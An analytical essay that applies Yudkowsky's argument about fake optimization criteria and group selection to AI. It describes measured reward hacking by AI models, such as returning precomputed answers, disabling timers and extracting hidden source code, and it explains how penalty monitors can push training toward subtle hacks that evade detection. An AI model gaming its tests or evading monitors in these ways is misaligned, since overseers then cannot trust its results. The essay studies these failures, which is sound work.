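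Even if Mercier and Sperber are right that people are biased in how they argue, that does not show that people choose their predictions by preference, because someone can argue one-sidedly for a forecast he reached honestly. The argument in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay holds only if arguing also changes belief, and there is some evidence that it does. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2019 study by two members of their team in which people deceived themselves because they wanted to be persuasive. In a later study of debaters, paying people to be accurate did not noticeably reduce the effect.

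### Did the biologists wish for harmony?

One reader of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* thought Yudkowsky was too harsh on the biologists. The biologists could have started from the observation that elephants, lions and humans have few young at a time compared with spiders and frogs, which suggests that something limits their breeding. A biologist who notices this and picks the wrong cause has made an ordinary scientific mistake. Wynne-Edwards did present his theory as an explanation of something he had observed. Williams's point that apparent restraint often benefits the animal itself is a good reason to reject the theory, but it does not explain why anyone believed it.

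The reader's explanation also makes the tribe example less apt. The tribe member is looking for a solution to a problem and overlooks some of the options. Wynne-Edwards thought he had already seen the solution in nature and was looking for its cause, so failing to imagine cannibalism would have mattered less. But his comparison with fishing boats under an agreed limit shows that he did have a human arrangement in mind, so he may have been anthropomorphizing without any wish for harmony.

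Yudkowsky says that once you know Wade's result, you can see how the biologists' sense of beauty misled them, but he gives no letters or drafts to show what they thought of first. A wrong prediction alone doesn't show what motivated it. In three experiments that Stavrova reports in *Social Perception of Forecasters*, people assumed that forecasters who thought an outcome likely also wanted it. That assumption is often right, but an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology notes that supporters of a political party are sometimes pessimistic about its chances.

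A pattern across many mistakes would be better evidence, because people who predict what they would prefer should mostly err in that direction. In the comments, Yudkowsky says he sees this in amateurs who propose group selection. He says they always suggest a noble sacrifice with some beautiful result, never cannibalism, and never do the mathematics. But a simpler explanation is that people turn to group selection only when self-denial puzzles them, since individual selection already explains why an animal would eat its neighbours' eggs.

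Researchers could test Yudkowsky's account by describing Wade's method to people who do not know the result, then asking first what they would like to happen and then what they expect. Half of them could see a list of possible outcomes, including cannibalism, before answering. If the list corrected their forecasts, the error came mainly from failing to think of cannibalism. If people who wanted peaceful beetles still predicted them after seeing the list, their preference was more likely the cause.

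## The parallel with predictions about AI

Yudkowsky thought of artificial intelligence as an optimization process years before he wrote *Fake Optimization Criteria*. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) he apologizes for still calling the machine he has in mind an "Artificial Intelligence", and says that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. By "Friendly" he means that its goals are good for people. *Fake Optimization Criteria* never mentions AI. The closest it comes is the imagined machine that loads a morality as a file. Yudkowsky calls this machine a "consequentialist optimization process" and wants it for checking people's arguments.

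Yudkowsky was a little more open in the comments under *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* that November. The economist Barkley Rosser had complained that the dispute over group selection was hardly a tragedy, since nobody died in it. Yudkowsky answered that he had a "unique professional perspective" on how tragic such thinking was likely to be. In his parody of it, someone promises wonderful results from optimizing for some criterion X, and cannibalism follows. He said that later posts would make his meaning clear.

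*Fake Utility Functions*, posted on 6 December 2007, discusses the AI problem openly. Yudkowsky takes some of the blame for people's hope of programming a single principle into a superintelligence, because he had once called an AI's optimization criterion its "supergoal". He meant only the goal from which its other goals derive, but some readers looked for the greatest goal of all. He still notes that the blog is not yet ready to discuss Friendly AI. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, posted in August 2008, he admits to "a fairly heavy subtext here about Unfriendly AI".

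### The argument

One of the simple goals people suggested to Yudkowsky was complexity. When he asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, they replied that the relationship between parent and child is complex, so the superintelligence would encourage it. He objects that a machine searching for complexity would look for something more complex. On one standard measure, the length of the shortest full description, random noise is more complex than anything orderly. The machine could therefore increase complexity by replacing the family with noise.

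As with group selection, someone predicting what an AI will do names a criterion, thinks of a pleasant way to satisfy it, and stops looking. The optimizer ranks outcomes by the criterion alone, so it produces the pleasant one only if nothing else within its reach scores higher or is found sooner. Like the professed egoist, the person who argues this way is relying on another value without acknowledging it. Yudkowsky points out that someone who really valued complexity would defend a mother's love because it adds complexity, rather than recommend complexity because it protects a mother's love.

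A natural reply is that a capable machine would know what we meant. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that an AI learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and Yudkowsky objected that it might then fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes Hibbard's answer that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation and that a machine better than people at reading expressions would not be fooled by such pictures, a claim neither man could test at the time.

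### Two measured cases

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The designers wanted faster code, and they scored the program on its running time, provided its output matched a known correct answer. o3 wrote a program that found the answer the scoring system had already computed and returned that. The program also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it seemed to run almost instantly.

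METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 hacked every time. METR thinks it may have missed some cases. It suggests that RE-Bench made hacking easier because o3 could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder. Either way, an optimizer does not always take the solution we would dislike. Wade's beetles already ate eggs, and o3 hacked most where it could see exactly how it was scored.

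Hibbard was partly right, because o3 could often distinguish a hack from a solution. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted. But the score came from a program that could not distinguish hacks from solutions. Hibbard's machine would reliably avoid making smiley faces only if the good judgement were in the criterion itself, rather than just somewhere in the machine.

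METR told o3 not to cheat on one task, but this made almost no difference, and most runs still contained a plan to hack. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research with real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a smaller replication in which o3 hacked in all 10 runs. Clearer instructions again did not help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation cut the number to 3.

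METR pays its human testers more for higher scores on these tasks, but it knows of only one who hacked a task the way the models do. The comparison is not quite fair, because the testers could cheat more easily by starting the clock late, and a few did.

A year later, the problem was bad enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR tries to estimate the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in this way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate is 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures,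 71 hours if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures reliable.

The problem extends beyond Sol. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours.

These cases support the claim that a search can satisfy a criterion in ways its author did not want. They are weaker evidence that people predict what they would prefer, because METR, unlike Wynne-Edwards, expected some cheating and had tried to design its tasks to prevent it.

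They are also weak evidence about a model's lasting goals. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score in these tests, so the hacking is probably left over from training, where it was rewarded. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from where it assumed they were stored, although there were none to read. That looks more like a habit than a long-term plan. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's test report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, but reports no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

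### Training or the trained model?

Natural selection resembles the process that trains a model more than it resembles the model. The LessWrong post *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour produced by selection from behaviour guided by prediction. A population of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic because those without resistance die, while a hacker breaks into a secure system by working out what will happen at each step. According to the post, the products of selection often do badly when conditions change. For example, human appetites evolved when rich food was scarce, and some people now eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts.

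Anyone forecasting an AI therefore has to decide whether to predict the training process or the trained model. "Training on this scoring program will favour code that steals the answer" is a prediction about the training process. Wade's experiment is a good model for it, because both cases require working out which behaviours raise the quantity being selected for. To predict that "this model will steal answers when it runs a laboratory", the forecaster needs to know both the selection criterion and what habits or aims the training left in the model.

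Yudkowsky accepts this distinction. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he says that "humans are trying to maximize fitness" is the exact opposite of what evolutionary psychology teaches. But his example about complexity assumes a machine that has complexity as its goal and plans how to achieve it. Developers train language models on examples and scores instead of writing in a goal, and must then find out what the training produced. The 2007 argument applies directly to language models only at the training stage.

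Yudkowsky's warning can apply again later, because selection can produce planners. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that Yudkowsky's idea of an optimization process covers both selection, which tries many candidates and keeps the best, and control, which has only one attempt, like a heat-seeking missile that must correct its course as it flies. A chess program can combine the two, since it has only one game to win but compares many moves before making each one. Evolution likewise produced animals that plan. If training produces a model that plans toward some goal of its own, a forecaster needs to know both the criterion used in training and the model's own goal, and may know only the first.

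o3 did plan within a task, since it often described its hack before carrying it out. Whether it had any aim that lasted beyond the task is a separate matter, on which METR's counts are silent.

Some readers of *Optimisation* doubt that training is a form of selection. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model slightly to reduce its errors. One reader objects that this involves no population and no rejected candidates. Another replies that gradient descent in effect selects among the small steps available, and has as little foresight as natural selection. The parallel can hold either way, because neither process favours an outcome for being pleasant. But the two processes may well find different solutions to the same problem, so evolution is a poor guide to which hack a model will learn first.

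### Changing the criterion

Developers can look at the results of training and change the criterion, which nobody does for wild foxes. A reader of *Fake Utility Functions* raised a version of this point in 2007, asking why an AI could not be managed like an employee. An employee, the reader wrote, usually has only a rough idea of what the boss wants, but he asks when in doubt, and the boss watches him more closely when mistakes seem likely.

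Some evidence suggests that correction works. *Reward Hacking* reports hacking rates on the impossible coding problems of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and 37.5% for Mythos Preview. An instruction not to hack lowered these rates to 37.5% and 20.0%, respectively. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was scoring 0.0% on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems, according to the news site Transformer.

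Even after a criterion is corrected, training still favours whatever scores highest on it, which may not be what the designers want. METR describes a tempting fix in which a second model monitors for hacks and subtracts points when it finds one. Suppose that this monitor catches 90% of crude hacks and 20% of subtle ones, and that a hack earns 1 point if it goes undetected and loses 1 if it is caught. A crude hack then averages −0.8 points and a subtle one 0.6. If an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, it averages 0.3. Training will therefore remove the crude hacks and favour the subtle ones over honest work. Raising the penalty to 5 points lowers the subtle hack's average to −0.2, but a hack that the monitor catches only 10% of the time would still average 0.4.

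METR cites experiments in which strong training pressure of this kind led models to evade the monitor. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then fixing them in the scoring program. That is harder, and people can fix only the loopholes that they or the monitor have noticed.

A falling rate is therefore hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A sceptic could object that no result would then count as good news. METR answers that good news would have to come from deep access to a company's internal systems, not from tests before release.

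OpenAI makes a narrower concession in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. In an exchange quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a critic remarks that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment (a model having the goals its makers want). An OpenAI employee agrees, but maintains that Astra is more aligned than Sol. Both may be right, since a model that cheats less is more useful and probably better behaved, but the test covers only the temptations to cheat that its designers thought of.

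### Models that learn from human writing

The strongest objection to the parallel is that language models, unlike natural selection, learn from people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, make this case in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and to do that well it has to model the people and characters who appear in it. Further training picks out and refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. On this view, you can predict what an AI assistant will do much as you would predict what a person will do, by asking what sort of character would behave as it has so far.

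The best evidence Marks and colleagues offer is that training a model to insert security flaws into code can lead it to produce statements that it wants to harm people, although the training data never mention harm. They explain that somebody who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training shifts the Assistant toward a malicious character. If the prompts ask for insecure code, writing the same code is just following instructions, and the broader malice does not appear. Someone predicting the model's behavior from the training criterion alone would have had no reason to expect this difference.

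In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky argues against relying on AI to resemble humans. He says children can develop empathy even in bad surroundings only because humans inherit a "prespecified parts list" from which kindness is easy to build. Other minds might not have those parts. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares similarly argue that a modern AI can learn to predict what people say without coming to think or want as they do.

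Marks and colleagues could answer that human writing also supplies parts for a model to build from. Their account depends on the model reusing what it learned about characters, and they report that some of the same internal patterns are active when a model reads about a trait and when the Assistant displays it. But a pattern that produces kind words in familiar conversations may not produce kind acts in unfamiliar ones. The dispute is over whether the model copies whatever makes people's kindness hold up under pressure, not over whether it copies at all.

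The paper itself describes how human likeness could mislead. If developers train an assistant to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch among characters until it finds one that a particular user can't resist. Each character would seem human and none would aim to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would. You would have to look at the training criterion to foresee this.

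One experiment in the paper resembles the studies of wishful prediction. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. They had the model continue the user's message from the point where the coin lands. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1%. Before its training as an assistant, the model gave about even odds in tests of this kind. The assistant's preferences had apparently influenced text that was meant to be the user's.

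Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory explains. Programs that learned chess and Go purely by playing became superhuman without any human character to imitate, so longer training on scores could make language models less human-like too. Marks and colleagues did not see their theory weaken during 2025, when such training grew a great deal. METR's results suggest that the theory is incomplete, since anyone forecasting from METR's paid human testers would have wrongly expected o3 to hardly ever hack. Thinking about human character may be a good way to predict which behaviours go together, but the criterion is a better guide to which ones training will reward.

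### Pessimistic forecasts

People who fear AI can make the same mistake as people who trust it. It is anthropomorphism to expect a machine to crave power or resent its makers simply because a person in its position would, just as it is to believe that a wasp bears you a grudge. *Optimisation* gives the political example of extremists who believe that "the system" is designed to keep them from owning a house. They may be right that it works against them, but still greatly overestimate how much anyone planned it. Words such as "cheating" can similarly lead people to read too much intent into what o3 does.

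With language models, the pessimist may be right for an unexpected reason. If Marks and colleagues are correct, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, because human writing is full of them. They also show how easily the influence of human writing can mislead people about a model's goals. When they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI disaster. They think it extremely implausible that anything in its later training encouraged that goal, which suggests the model was repeating a familiar story rather than confessing.

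Pessimists can avoid the error by arguing from the training criterion, as METR does in one passage. An AI that shares its developers' aims is unlikely to hack its tests. An AI with other aims might hack them deliberately, because a high score would protect those aims from further training. Where hacking raises scores, training could therefore favour the second AI. This forecast is as pessimistic as one about a resentful machine, but it does not assume resentment, and researchers can check its steps. The least certain step is that training produces models with lasting aims to protect, and the hacking METR counted does not establish it.
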